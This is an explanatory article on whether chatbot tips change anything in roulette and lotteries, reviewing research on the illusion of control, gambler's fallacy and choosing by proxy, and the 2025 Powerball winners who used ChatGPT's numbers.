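# Chatbot advice and the illusion of control in games of chance

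## What advice can and cannot change in a game of chance

A person playing online roulette might ask a chatbot, a conversational AI system built on a large language model, whether to bet on red or black for the next spin. The chatbot might name a colour, with or without reasons, or refuse to pick. People also ask chatbots for lottery numbers and betting systems. No reply can make the hoped-for result more likely, but it can affect the stake, the money put at risk on one bet, because the person has not yet decided how much to bet. Psychologists and economists have studied similar situations since the 1970s, using lottery tickets, dice, coin flips and predictions in sealed envelopes, and much of that work predates chatbots.

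Roulette, like a lottery or a fair coin flip, is a game of pure chance, meaning that no skill, knowledge or choice of the player can make a given outcome more likely. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, of which 18 are red, 18 are black and one is a green zero. A player can win more often by covering more of the table, but the payouts are correspondingly smaller, and the bets do not affect where the ball stops.

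### Why the tip carries no information

Two events are independent when learning that one of them happened leaves the probability of the other where it was. Suppose an advisor names red. The advice may rest on the last fifty results, on a birthday, or on everything in a language model's training text. On a fair wheel none of that has any connection with the next resting place of the ball, so the advice and the spin are independent, and the probability of both happening is simply the product of their separate probabilities. That gives

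P(red | advisor says red) = P(red) × P(advisor says red) / P(advisor says red) = P(red) = 18/37.

The left-hand side is the probability of red given that the advisor says red. It is 48.6%, the same as the probability of red without the advice.

A weather forecast is useful because a competent forecaster announces rain more often before wet days than before dry ones. A roulette advisor, however, names red just as often before a red spin as before any other. An advisor who names a colour will be right 18 times in 37 in the long run, whether they always answer "red", toss a coin or analyse patterns in the recent results.

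For the same reason, past results do not help a player predict the next one. *Return to player*, a guidance page from Britain's Gambling Commission, states that on purely random machines, earlier wins and losses do not change the odds of the current game. The page also describes "compensated" machines, whose chance of paying a prize does vary with previous results, but roulette has no counterpart to these. A worn or tilted wheel would be another exception, since a player who logged thousands of spins might find that some pockets come up too often. The useful information would be in that log, which a typed question about red or black does not include.

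### What a bet on red costs

The house edge is the average share of each stake that the player loses. In roulette, a bet on red pays even money, so a €10 bet wins or loses €10. Over 37 spins, the player wins 18 times and loses 19 on average, for a loss of €10 on €370 staked. The edge is 1/37, or 2.7%. *The house edge*, a Tasmanian information page for gamblers from Know Your Odds, gives the same figure. A bet on a single number wins on average only once in 37 spins but pays 35 to 1, so the average loss is the same.

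A hundred €10 bets on a colour at roulette lose €27 on average, or 2.7% of the money staked, whether the player, a spouse or a chatbot picks the colours. If the tips make the player confident enough to stake €13 each time, the average loss rises to €35. Staying for 130 spins at €10 has the same effect. Free advice therefore increases the average loss only if it leads the player to bet more, or more often. Betting systems such as doubling the stake after every loss change the size of individual bets, but the player still loses an average of 2.7% of the total staked.

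These are averages, and a single evening can look very different. Over a hundred €10 bets, the typical swing around the average (one standard deviation) is about €100, nearly four times the expected loss. The Gambling Commission similarly warns that a gaming machine's advertised return is an average over a great many games and is no guide to one session. Roughly 36 in 100 people who let a chatbot call a hundred spins will finish with a profit, which can look like a reason to ask it again.

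Some advice does change the expected loss. A double-zero roulette wheel has 38 pockets and an edge of 5.3% on red, so switching to a single-zero table roughly halves the expected loss. The choice of game matters even more. Know Your Odds puts the edge in Tasmania at about 1.2% for baccarat, 7.7% for the big wheel, up to 13% for gaming machines and 25% for keno, a lottery-style numbers game. On €1,000 of total stakes, the expected loss is therefore about €12 at baccarat and €250 at keno. Lottery players can avoid popular numbers to lower the risk of splitting a jackpot. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) lists this among the arguments gamblers use to persuade themselves that they have some control. The argument is sound about the size of the prize, but avoiding popular numbers does not change the chance of winning.

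### Following, feeling surer and staking more

A person who gets tips from a chatbot may follow them, feel surer of winning because of them, and bet more. People who worry about such tips tend to treat these three effects as one. Each must be measured separately, because evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Players are counted as following the advice if their bet matches it. With two colours to choose from, someone who ignores the advice will still match it about half the time, so the rate of agreement has to be well above 50% to suggest that the advice had any effect. When the advice is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance a person moves from a first estimate towards the recommendation. Following the advice need not be a mistake. The player has to pick a colour somehow, and since neither is a better bet, taking the chatbot's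 suggestion is as reasonable as tossing a coin. Some people may also like being able to blame the chatbot if they lose.

Feeling surer of winning is a belief, so researchers have to ask players about it. They can compare the answers with the true probability, which for red on a single-zero roulette wheel is 18/37, or about 49%. A player who puts the chance of red at 60% after reading a tip is wrong, but the error costs nothing if the stake doesn't change. Similarly, someone who buys one lottery ticket a week and feels confident about this week's numbers has the same expected loss as a pessimistic neighbour who also buys one.

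A larger bet after a tip suggests that the player is more confident, but does not prove it. A player may also bet more after a win because the winnings feel like spare cash, or because the evening has become exciting. The same problem arises in research. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) sold predictions of fair coin flips and recorded separately whether buyers bet with the prediction and how much they bet. Both measures suggested that buyers trusted the predictions, but the experimenters inferred the buyers' confidence largely from the size of their bets, and did not ask them at each flip how likely they thought they were to win.

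### Believing in control and believing in prediction

The best-known possible explanation for why a worthless tip would make someone more confident is the illusion of control. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) introduced the term and defines it as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. The theory behind it is that people become overconfident because their own actions seem to matter when a game of chance includes features of skilled activity, such as choice and practice. Langer's experiments included lottery players who had or had not chosen their own tickets.

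A roulette player who trusts a chatbot's prediction of red may have an illusion of predictability rather than an illusion of control. The illusion of predictability is the belief that someone or something can foresee a random outcome, and it does not require believing that anyone can influence that outcome. The player may think the chatbot has found a pattern in the spins and can predict the result without affecting the ball, as astronomers predict eclipses without causing them.

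The older literature often blurs this distinction. Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013), in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, discuss a classic coin-guessing study long treated as evidence for the illusion of control. They point out that participants estimated how many flips they had predicted correctly and how many of the next hundred they would get right, and rated how good they were at predicting, but were never asked whether they thought they had any control. Presson (1997), in *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments*, makes the broader complaint that few researchers had directly measured how much influence people felt they had over an outcome. Most had inferred it from people's confidence in their predictions or the price they wanted for a lottery ticket. An earlier review by Presson and a colleague had found smaller effects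 with direct questions about control than with indirect measures.

In tests with 91 students and then 182, all of them women, Presson also found that the various judgments did not form a single factor. Students' estimates of their own performance in guessing coins and dice separated from their judgments about whether pressing a key turned on a light. Part of this split may reflect the different tasks, and it does not exactly match the distinction between control and prediction. Still, the split makes it hard to treat a high score on any one of these measures as proof of a belief in control.

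There is a case for using "illusion of control" in a broader sense. Clark and Wohl describe "predictive control", in which a gambler who cannot influence the game tries to master it by reading signs, for instance by taking a losing streak to mean that a win is due. Ejova and colleagues studied how 334 people explained their wins in a football-themed gambling game. Answers about skill and strategy formed one cluster and answers about luck another, but people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other.

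The two illusions would have opposite effects on a player who takes advice. If confidence comes from choosing for oneself, a player who lets a chatbot choose should feel less sure of winning than one who picks the colour unaided. If it comes from believing that the chatbot can foresee the spin, the same player should feel more sure. A third possibility lies between them: control by proxy, in which a person tries to influence a chance outcome by handing the choice to someone they think is luckier or more able. An experiment that finds people surer of numbers they picked themselves is therefore weak evidence of how they would feel about numbers from a machine they believe to be clever.

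### Runs of colours and runs of correct calls

Two errors about sequences feed these beliefs. One is the gambler's fallacy, the expectation that a run of one random outcome will give way to the opposite outcome. The standard example is from 18 August 1913, when black came up 26 times in a row at a roulette table in Monte Carlo. According to the account quoted in Fallacy Files' *The Gambler's Fallacy*, a rush to bet on red began at about the fifteenth black, and players doubled and tripled their stakes. The odds of 26 blacks in a row from any given starting spin are about 1 in 137 million. But by the time the rush began, fifteen of them had already happened, and red on the sixteenth spin had its usual 18/37 chance. Switching to red did not change the players' expected loss, but tripling the stake tripled it.

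The hot-hand belief is the expectation that a run of successes will continue. Players act on it when they bet more on a fourth spin because they, or a chatbot, called the previous three correctly. Such runs are common. About one in every eighteen people who ask a chatbot for four calls will get four correct ones.

One person can make both errors, even though they sound like opposites, because the gambler's fallacy concerns the wheel and the hot hand concerns the person guessing. Croson and Sundali (2005), in *The Gambler's Fallacy and the Hot Hand*, looked for both in videotapes of casino patrons. Roulette players tended to bet against long streaks and to bet on more numbers after a win than after a loss. Both biases were statistically significant but small. The tapes show what people bet but not what they believed, so winners might have bet on more numbers partly because they had more chips.

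### Where information does help

Sports betting and poker are different because advice can change a player's chance of winning. A football tip may contain news of an injury that the odds do not yet reflect, and a poker player who calculates well will, over time, win money from one who does not. Clark and Wohl note that gamblers in these games still overrate their own skill, although skill does affect their results.

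Some information about a match may not be enough to make a profit, because bookmakers set odds so that the implied probabilities add up to more than 100%, and the excess is their margin. Take a match with two possible results, each at decimal odds of 1.90, so that a winning €10 bet returns €19. These odds imply a probability of 52.6% for each result, or 105.3% in total. A bettor whose pick has a true 50% chance of winning loses an average of 50 cents per €10 bet. If good advice leads the bettor to a pick with a 55% chance at the same odds, the average result is a gain of 45 cents. Such advice is hard to find because, as Know Your Odds warns, betting companies have specialist systems and data that ordinary bettors can't access.

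## Choosing one's own lottery ticket and guessing coin flips

Lottery players have nothing to study beforehand, yet many would rather choose their own numbers than take a machine's random pick. The idea that choosing makes them more confident of winning goes back to a few lottery experiments from 1975, and researchers have since tested it on thousands of people.

### Langer's lottery tickets

In the best known of these experiments, Langer offered office workers $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose a card. The experimenter gave another 26 people a card that matched one somebody else had chosen. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and those who had been given one asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

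Another of the lotteries had 26 tickets and one winner. Some tickets showed letters of the alphabet and others showed unfamiliar symbols, and again only some people could choose their ticket. Two days before the draw, an experimenter phoned the ticket holders and offered to swap their ticket for one with a 1 in 21 chance, which would have raised their chance of winning from 3.8% to 4.8%. People were less likely to accept if they had chosen their ticket, and also if it showed a letter. Chodzyńska and Polak (2020), in *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control*, point out that this experiment had only 52 participants across four conditions.

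Langer also varied how involved people were with their ticket. Clark and Wohl describe a lottery in which each ticket had three numbers. Some people learned their numbers one at a time over successive days, while others learned all three when they bought the ticket. On the day of the draw, everyone could swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the old ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Those who had learned their numbers gradually also said they were more confident of winning, which is closer to direct evidence of a belief than a selling price.

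### Skill cues or a rule of thumb

Langer named four cues that can make a game of chance feel like a game of skill: choice, familiarity, involvement and competition. All four matter in chess, where a player does better by choosing good moves, knowing the openings, concentrating and facing a weak opponent. To study competition, she had people cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous, though the opponent's manner could not affect which card came up.

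Thompson, Armstrong and Thomas (1998) proposed a different mechanism, the control heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people feel in control of an outcome when they intended it and see a connection between it and what they did. A roulette player who wants red, bets on red and sees the ball land on red meets both conditions. The shortcut works well for light switches and car brakes but misleads people in roulette, even if they don't think the game takes skill.

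Either mechanism could affect someone who asks a chatbot for help. Spending an hour refining a request for lottery numbers would be a form of involvement. Someone who asked for a colour, bet on it and won would have both the intention to win and an apparent connection between their action and the result.

Chodzyńska and Polak extend the control heuristic by suggesting that people may estimate their chance of winning from how controllable the game feels and ignore the odds, even when the odds are easy to work out. If so, showing people the odds should lower their estimates.

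### Reasons to keep a ticket

Someone can ask $8.67 for a $1 ticket without thinking it more likely to win than any other. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski et al., 2021) gives two other possible reasons. People who chose a card may have liked the player on it, or they may have feared the regret of giving up a ticket they had picked and then watching it win. Clark and Wohl add that people tend to value things more once they own them, and that a win may feel better to someone who thinks "I made that happen". These motives could explain the high prices and the refused swaps, but they don't so easily explain why people who learned their numbers gradually were more confident.

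To test whether choosing affects the belief itself, Klusowski et al. ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, most of them online. They registered their analysis plan for each one in advance. In the first experiment, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated how likely they felt they were to win 20 cents. Choosers averaged 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others 5.45. It made no difference whether the computer had already drawn the winning number.

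Several of the experiments measured how much people bet. In one, participants received 50 cents and bet as much of it as they liked on a number from one to six. A winning bet paid six times the stake. The average stake was 21 cents whether or not people had chosen the number. Klusowski et al. then varied the game, partly because the odds might have been too obvious.

| Game | Average stake, chosen option | Average stake, random option |
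|---|---|---|
| One winning number out of six | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| Wheel with six colours | $0.12 | $0.11 |
| Two winning numbers needed | $0.26 | $0.28 |
| Between one and five winning numbers out of six | $0.27 | $0.26 |
| Unknown share of winning numbers out of ten | $0.27 | $0.28 |
| Six numbers, each with a 35% chance | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Six numbers, with chances from 10% to 60% | $0.25 | $0.20 |

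Only the game with unequal chances produced a statistically significant difference. Choosers in that game could pick a number with a better chance of winning, and they sensibly bet more on it. The measure can therefore detect a difference, so insensitivity is unlikely to explain the results in the other games. A single experiment of this size could still miss an effect of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. But the small differences in the table go in both directions, which would be odd if choosing reliably made people bolder.

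Klusowski et al. got the same result with identical-looking chocolates, where people who chose one did not expect to enjoy it more. In a side test, 69% of 152 people had a chocolate picked at random instead of choosing one themselves, so people do not always want the choice, at least when little depends on it.

### Beliefs people already held

Four of the experiments did find a difference. Participants saw two, three or four identical boxes, one of which contained $1, and estimated the probability that their box had the money. The largest gap was in an experiment with three boxes, where participants who chose their box put the probability at 35.6% on average and those with a randomly selected box put it at 32.1%. In the other three experiments the gap was about two percentage points.

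Such a gap can arise even if choosing changes nobody's mind. Suppose one person in five wrongly believes that the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each, while everyone else gives each box a third. If people can choose, the believers all take the middle box, and the average estimate is 36.7%. If a computer hands out the boxes at random, only a third of the believers get the middle one, and the average is 33.3%. In this example, choice only lets people act on a mistaken belief they already held. One in five is a realistic share, since between 76% and 85% of participants in these four experiments estimated their own box's chance exactly right.

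In their last two experiments, Klusowski et al. also asked some participants for estimates before anyone had chosen or received a box. Between a quarter and a third of these people already favoured one box over another, despite being told that all three had the same chance. If choosing creates an illusion, people's estimates for their favourite box should rise after they choose, but they were slightly lower: 38.4% after choosing against 39.9% before in one experiment, and 37.3% against 38.0% in the other. A weakness of these two experiments is that choosers and non-choosers differed by a point or less in what they thought of their own box, so there was little of the earlier gap left to explain.

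Older evidence points the other way. *The deployment of personal luck* (2002), by Wohl and Enzle, reports that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel luckier and think they were more likely to win. Mistaken beliefs they held before choosing might explain some of that too.

In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the final three-box experiment with 3,064 people in the United States. The share who gave any box a probability outside 33% to 34% was 22.0% among people who had chosen a box, 22.2% among people with a random box and 20.7% among people who gave their estimates beforehand. Monson and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis because, unlike an ordinary significance test, it can measure the evidence that there is no effect. The data were 50 times more likely if choosers and people with a random box did not differ than if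 they did.

Monson and colleagues also measured passive superstition, the belief that forces such as fate or the stars determine what happens, whatever the person does. One questionnaire item was the claim that horoscopes are right too often for it to be a coincidence. People who scored higher were much more likely to give the boxes unequal chances. Passive superstition is closer to an illusion of predictability than to an illusion of control, because believers may look for signs of the outcome but don't expect to change it.

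Having gambled in the past year did not predict unequal estimates, but among gamblers, more severe gambling problems did. When Monson and colleagues took superstition into account, recreational gamblers' odds of giving unequal estimates were about a third lower than non-gamblers', while high-risk gamblers' odds were 78% higher. These are correlations, so they can't show whether mistaken beliefs lead to gambling problems or the other way round. The task was also a single round for a $1 prize, and participants risked none of their own money. Choice might have more effect in longer or more engaging games.

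### Telling people the odds

The three-box experiments suggest that some people hold on to a mistaken belief even after reading that all the options are equally likely. Chodzyńska and Polak ran two experiments, each with 120 students in Poland, to test how much difference such information makes. Every student chose a card from a set laid out on a table and won 5 złoty if a computer then picked the same card. The experiments can show what happens when people learn the odds, but not whether choosing matters, because every student chose their own card.

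The first experiment used 25 cards. Half the students read, in bold red text, that the probability of winning was 4%. Before the draw, everyone used a slider to show how strongly they believed they would win. The average was 40% without the statement and 22% with it.

The wording of the slider question makes these figures hard to interpret. Someone who answers 40% when asked how much they believe they will win may be expressing hope, and might refuse a bet at those odds. Chodzyńska and Polak also asked for the objective chance of winning, and even students who had read that it was 4% estimated it at 9.5% on average. Some may have misunderstood the question or the percentage.

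The second experiment partly addressed this problem. It used 32 cards, and half the students read that one person in 32 would win, instead of a percentage, and saw 32 human figures, one of them red. These students put the objective chance at 3.5%, close to the true 3.1%. Yet they still expected, or at least hoped, to do better, rating their belief that they would win at 14%, compared with 36% among students who had not seen the odds.

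In both experiments, students were no more confident with lettered cards than with rune cards, so Langer's familiarity effect did not reappear. Playing was free, so neither experiment measured how much people would bet. But Chodzyńska and Polak describe a 1992 experiment by Bouts and Van Avermaet in which people bet on drawing a higher card than the experimenter. Those who had to estimate their chances before betting bet less than those who bet first.

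### Early wins in a rigged game

A player chooses a lottery ticket before winning or losing anything, but a player who has just guessed several spins correctly has a track record that might seem meaningful. Langer and Roth (1975), in *Heads I Win, Tails It's Chance*, tested the effect of early success by having people guess 30 coin tosses. They fixed the outcomes in advance so that everyone guessed exactly 15 correctly. One group got ten of the first 15 right and five of the last 15, another had the reverse, and a third had its wins and losses spread evenly.

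Afterwards, people with early wins rated themselves better at predicting such outcomes. They also remembered more correct guesses and expected to get more of the next 100 tosses right. The groups did not differ in how well they thought they would do if distracted or how much they thought they would improve with practice.

In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment online with 289 people, using the same three sequences. An animated woman asked "Heads or tails?" before each toss, and players won or lost 25 points per guess. People who had won early remembered about 1.5 more correct guesses out of 30 than those who had lost early, and expected 5.7 more out of the next 100. They also thought they would do better if distracted.

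Eben and colleagues consider this a successful replication with smaller effects than in the original, but none of the five comparisons between early winners and early losers reached the strength of evidence they had set as their target. They write that the same three questions showed an effect as in 1975, but the question about distraction showed one only in the replication. The question about being good at predicting had shown an effect in the original but gave little evidence either way in the replication. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a second study by Eben and colleagues that again found higher self-ratings after early wins, but it classes that study's overall result as mixed.

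Memory may be part of the explanation, since people who remember too many correct guesses will forecast too many. Ejova and colleagues criticized this study for never asking about control. They did ask about it in their own football-themed game, and ratings of control were highest when successes became more frequent over time, the opposite of the early-wins pattern. A gambler's sense of control and their confidence in the next guess may therefore respond differently to the same sequence of wins and losses.

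### Five fair flips and the bets that followed

The experiments with rigged coins also don't show how people respond to real luck. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025) reports five experiments in which more than 12,000 people each guessed five flips of a fair coin. Participants tossed a real quarter in two of the experiments and flipped a virtual coin in the others. Chance alone decided who did well, so in a group of 1,000, about 30 people would guess all five flips correctly and about 30 would get all five wrong.

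People who had guessed more flips correctly expected to do better on the next 20. They should all have forecast ten correct guesses, but each extra correct guess they had already made raised their forecast by between 0.7 and 1.2. The luckiest people mostly forecast only slightly more than ten, while the unluckiest gave forecasts further below ten. This asymmetry was greater with the virtual coin, perhaps because unlucky players suspected that the computer had cheated.

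In three of the experiments, people then chose a bet on their next five guesses. They picked a target and won the matching prize if they reached it, or nothing if they fell short. The table shows the prizes used with the virtual coin, the chance of reaching each target, and the resulting average payout.

| Correct guesses needed, out of five | Prize | Chance of success | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
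| 0 | $0.25 | 100% | $0.25 |
| At least 1 | $0.50 | 96.9% | $0.48 |
| At least 2 | $1.00 | 81.3% | $0.81 |
| At least 3 | $2.00 | 50.0% | $1.00 |
| At least 4 | $4.00 | 18.8% | $0.75 |
| 5 | $8.00 | 3.1% | $0.25 |

Three is the best target on average, whatever happened in the first five flips. But people who had guessed more flips correctly chose higher targets. Each extra correct guess raised the target by 0.10 to 0.17, so people who got all five right set targets 0.5 to 0.85 higher than people who got none. Raising the target from three to four costs 25 cents on average.

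This is evidence that luck in a game of pure chance changes how much risk people take, but the effect is modest and did not appear on every measure. In one experiment, participants could take $1 for certain or play again for up to $6.25. Playing again was worth about 49 cents on average, and earlier success made no detectable difference to the choice. The bets were also free, so participants didn't have to decide how much of their own money to risk. In a casino, pessimism would save unlucky players money if it led them to bet less, while optimism would cost lucky players money.

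Understanding probability made little difference. People who correctly answered all four questions on a short probability test still raised their forecasts after success, though in two experiments less steeply than others did. Luck influenced their choice of bet as much as it influenced other people's. In one experiment, Roberts and colleagues also asked people to write advice on predicting coin flips. The more flips people had guessed correctly, the more confident they were that their advice would help someone else.

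A sense of control does not seem necessary for this kind of optimism. In the largest experiment, some participants made no predictions and earned money for heads. Some flipped a single coin, while others chose which of two coins to flip. In both groups, people who had seen more heads expected more heads in future, and choosing the coin did not strengthen the effect. People seemed to treat five flips as informative about the coin, even though they knew how coins work.

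Other results do fit the control heuristic. Among people who made predictions, success had a stronger effect on those who had switched between heads and tails than on those who always gave the same answer. Switching makes it easier for people to see an apparent connection between their predictions and the results. But the heuristic concerns outcomes people wanted, and Roberts and colleagues found that unwanted outcomes affected expectations at least as much. They therefore suggest that the illusion of control is part of a broader habit of expecting future results to resemble past ones.

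### Which part of the classic claim survives

Choice is the most thoroughly tested of Langer's four cues and has held up worst. Merely choosing a ticket does not seem to make people think it is more likely to win, and it did not make them stake more. Familiarity had no effect in the two Polish experiments. Klusowski et al. and Monson and colleagues did not test competition, and their short tasks demanded little involvement, so Langer's results for those two cues have not been tested on the same scale.

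Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little, but they doubt that this refutes Langer's idea. Real lottery players pick birthdays because those numbers feel special, or avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6 because it looks unlikely. In their view, choice is one of several things that can strengthen a belief that the game involves more than chance. They add that researchers in Quebec had trouble reproducing Langer's effects with simple coin and dice games. When the same team asked experienced gamblers to think aloud while playing a slot machine and a roulette game, most of the thoughts the gamblers voiced about the game were mistaken.

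Some people do expect to win more often than the odds warrant, as Langer observed in her definition. Superstition, hope or a few lucky guesses may lead them to expect this, and they can keep expecting it after learning the true odds. A player who takes lottery numbers from a chatbot therefore probably loses little confidence just by giving up the choice. However, these experiments compared choosing with random allocation, so they do not cover control by proxy. They also do not show how people react to a run of correct predictions by someone else. Players' own correct guesses did lead them to make riskier bets, even though they had every reason to think the coins were fair.

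## Letting another person or a chatbot pick the lottery numbers

Control by proxy could make a lottery player more confident in numbers picked by a chatbot that seems luckier or more capable than the player. Wohl and Enzle tested this idea with human partners in *Illusion of control by proxy* (2009), after earlier experiments on how people think about their own luck.

### Luck as a personal quality

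The earlier experiments, in *The deployment of personal luck*, began with a puzzle about Langer's lottery tickets. Choosing a good lettuce takes some skill, because a fresh one looks different from a wilted one, but nothing about a lottery ticket shows whether it will win. Wohl and Enzle suggested that people who choose a ticket feel they are using their luck, which they see as a personal trait.

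In one experiment, 50 students either chose a scratch card or received one that a computer had supposedly picked. Those who chose rated their chance of winning at 3.4 on a seven-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 2.4. Among the choosers, those who believed most in their own luck were the most hopeful about their card. The much larger experiments by Klusowski et al. found no such effect from choosing, so the gap may not be reliable.

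Another experiment gave everyone the same choice. Each student picked a ball numbered from one to eight, stood in front of a wheel, and would win $5 if it stopped on their number. Some held the ball, some had it on a post in front of them, and the rest left it on a table across the room. While the wheel turned, they rated their chance of winning and whether they could control the result.

| Where the ball was | Chance of winning (1 to 7) | Ability to influence the spin (1 to 7) |
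|---|---|---|
| In the student's hand | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| In view on a post | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| On a table across the room | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Everyone had the same one in eight chance of winning. Unlike most of the older research, this experiment asked people directly whether they felt in control, and their ratings rose and fell with their hopes of winning. But the students gave these ratings aloud to the experimenter, which may have encouraged them to give the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. The groups were also small. The paper reports 60 participants, but its statistics correspond to three groups of 15.

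### Borrowing someone else's luck

If some people are luckier than others, a player might do better by letting a luckier person choose. In the 2009 experiments described by Jarrett (2009) in *We like to exploit the luck of others*, students met or chatted online with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Some partners said they were very lucky or on a lucky run. Students were more likely to let these partners pick a scratch card or spin a roulette wheel for them than to let partners who had made no such claim.

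In the last of the three experiments, students whose partner was going to spin the wheel bet more money if they believed the partner was lucky. This is direct evidence that a proxy can make people risk more on a game of pure chance, but it concerns a partner with a reputation for luck, and every student in the comparison had a human partner. A cheerful partner who talks about a winning streak might also make gambling seem more fun, which could raise bets without changing anyone's estimate of the odds.

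A 2023 follow-up compared human proxies with a random number generator. In three experiments, a total of 249 participants could get lottery numbers from either source. The researchers varied how capable the person was (which psychologists call "agency") and how warm and cooperative they were ("communion"). They also included people with good and bad luck.

Participants avoided proxies who had only bad qualities and those who were warm but incapable. When the proxy had good qualities, participants were indifferent between that person and the random number generator. The researchers call this a preventative illusion of control, in which people try to keep a bad proxy from picking their numbers but do not seek out a good one.

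Avoiding an incapable proxy is as mistaken as seeking a capable one, because an incompetent person's lottery numbers win as often as anyone else's. Some participants may simply not have wanted to deal with an unpleasant person. The 2023 results do not contradict the earlier ones, because people can prefer a lucky partner to an ordinary one without preferring the lucky partner to a machine. With 249 people across three experiments, a slight preference for good proxies could also have gone undetected.

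### A chatbot as the proxy

None of these experiments used a chatbot. A chatbot resembles both options in the 2023 study because it converses like a person and produces numbers on request like a machine. If players see it as a capable partner or a random number generator, the results suggest they will be happy to use it but will not expect its numbers to be better. If they think it is incompetent, perhaps because they have seen it make silly mistakes, they may prefer to get their numbers elsewhere.

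Convenience may therefore explain most requests for lottery numbers. But the 2023 study recorded whom people chose, not how confident they felt or how much they would bet. A chatbot that gained a reputation for winning would be more like the lucky partner in the 2009 experiment, whose presence led people to bet more.

In *Lottery "strategies"*, Kachurka and Krawczyk (2020) analysed 89 books and 83 websites that tell players how to choose numbers. Many promised to turn the lottery into a game of skill, and some used technical language to appear authoritative, including a website that advertised software with "neural networks". Kachurka and Krawczyk also surveyed lottery players and found that those who used such strategies played more often. The strategies may encourage people to play, but frequent players also have more reason to look for a strategy.

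### Two winners in three days

News reports about winners who used its numbers could give a chatbot a reputation for being lucky without any seller's help. In September 2025, two American women won prizes in Powerball, a US lottery, with numbers from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Powerball players pick five numbers from 1 to 69 for the white balls and one from 1 to 26 for the red ball, called the Powerball.

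Tammy Carvey, a 45-year-old from Wyandotte, Michigan, asked ChatGPT for a set of numbers when the Powerball jackpot passed $1 billion, according to a Michigan Lottery account reported by CBS News. She bought a ticket online for the 6 September draw and matched four white balls and the Powerball, which pays $50,000. She had paid extra for the Power Play option, which doubled her prize to $100,000. According to Global News, the Michigan Lottery responded to her story by stating that its draws are random and that AI cannot predict them.

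TechRadar's *ChatGPT won this woman $100,000* mistakenly lists the winning numbers as ChatGPT's picks: 11, 23, 44, 61 and 62, with 17 as the Powerball. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) confirms that these were the numbers drawn. Had Carvey played them, she would have won a share of the nearly $1.8 billion jackpot. The mistake makes ChatGPT's prediction look perfect, although one of its six numbers was wrong.

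*She used ChatGPT to win a lottery and then donated the money* (2025), a Washington Post story reprinted by Newstalk ZB, reports that Carrie Edwards, a retiree from Midlothian, Virginia, won $150,000 with numbers from ChatGPT. She asked, "Do you have any winning numbers for me?" ChatGPT began its reply with "Luck is luck" and then gave her numbers. They won no large prize in the draw she had meant to enter. But she had accidentally selected "draw two", which also entered them in the next draw, two days later, where they matched four white balls and the Powerball. Power Play tripled the $50,000 prize, and Edwards gave the money to three charities.

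Neither woman's story suggests that ChatGPT made her confident of winning. A huge jackpot attracted Carvey, and Edwards at first thought the message about her prize was a scam. But ChatGPT's reply may have affected how much Edwards spent. She says in *Virginia Resident Donates Her $150K Lottery Winnings* (Northern Virginia Magazine, 2025) that ChatGPT gave her five sets of numbers and that she entered them. At $2 a line plus $1 for Power Play, five lines in two draws cost $30, while one line in one draw costs $3. A chatbot that offers five lines to someone who wanted one could lead that person to spend more without changing their beliefs about the odds.

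### How many winners chance produces

Powerball has 292,201,338 possible lines. To win $50,000, a line must have the right Powerball and exactly four of the five winning white balls. Any of the five winning white balls can be missing, and any of the 64 losing ones can take its place, so there are 5 × 64 = 320 such lines. The chance of winning this prize is 320 in 292,201,338, or 1 in 913,129, which matches the odds in the Oklahoma Lottery's *What is Double Play?*.

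If people buy five million tickets with one chatbot-picked line each, over any number of draws, the expected number of $50,000 winners is 5,000,000 / 913,129, or about 5.5. If the lines are random and independent, the chance of at least one winner is 99.6%, and the chance of two or more is about 97%.

| Prize | Odds per line | Expected winners among five million lines |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot | 1 in 292,201,338 | 0.02 |
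| $1 million | 1 in 11,688,054 | 0.4 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 913,129 | 5.5 |
| $100 for four white balls | 1 in 36,525 | 137 |
| Any prize | 1 in 24.9 | about 200,000 |

Five million is an assumption, but it is not unreasonably high. More than 9.9 million tickets won a prize in Carvey's draw, according to Powerball's announcement in Public Gaming. At odds of 1 in 24.9, that implies roughly 250 million lines were played, so five million would be 2% of them.

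The same announcement lists 232 tickets that won $50,000 and 90 that won $100,000 for the same match with Power Play. Carvey's was one of these 322. If chatbots had picked 2% of the lines in that draw, about six of the 322 winners would have used one, even though the chatbots couldn't predict the numbers. Evidence that they could would be a share of winners well above their share of tickets, and neither share can be estimated from a single win.

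Players would spend $10 million on five million lines at $2 each. The five or six winners of $50,000 would together receive about $274,000 on average, while about 4.8 million lines would win nothing.

### Why the losing tickets go unreported

Lotteries like to publicize winners, but losing $2 on a chatbot's numbers gets no press release. Virginia's rules, as set out in the Virginia Register of Regulations, allow the lottery to disclose winners' names, home towns and prizes, although since 2025 it has needed the consent of anyone who wins $1 million or more. The Virginia Lottery publicized Edwards's donations, and newspapers around the world picked up the story.

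People rarely report losing with numbers picked by a chatbot, but a journalist did in BetaNews' *I asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek to generate some random lottery numbers*. The writer bought a ticket for EuroMillions, a European lottery, with a chatbot's numbers and later updated the article to say "I didn't win!" The article was already online because there was something odd about the numbers. Otherwise, this loss would probably have gone unreported too.

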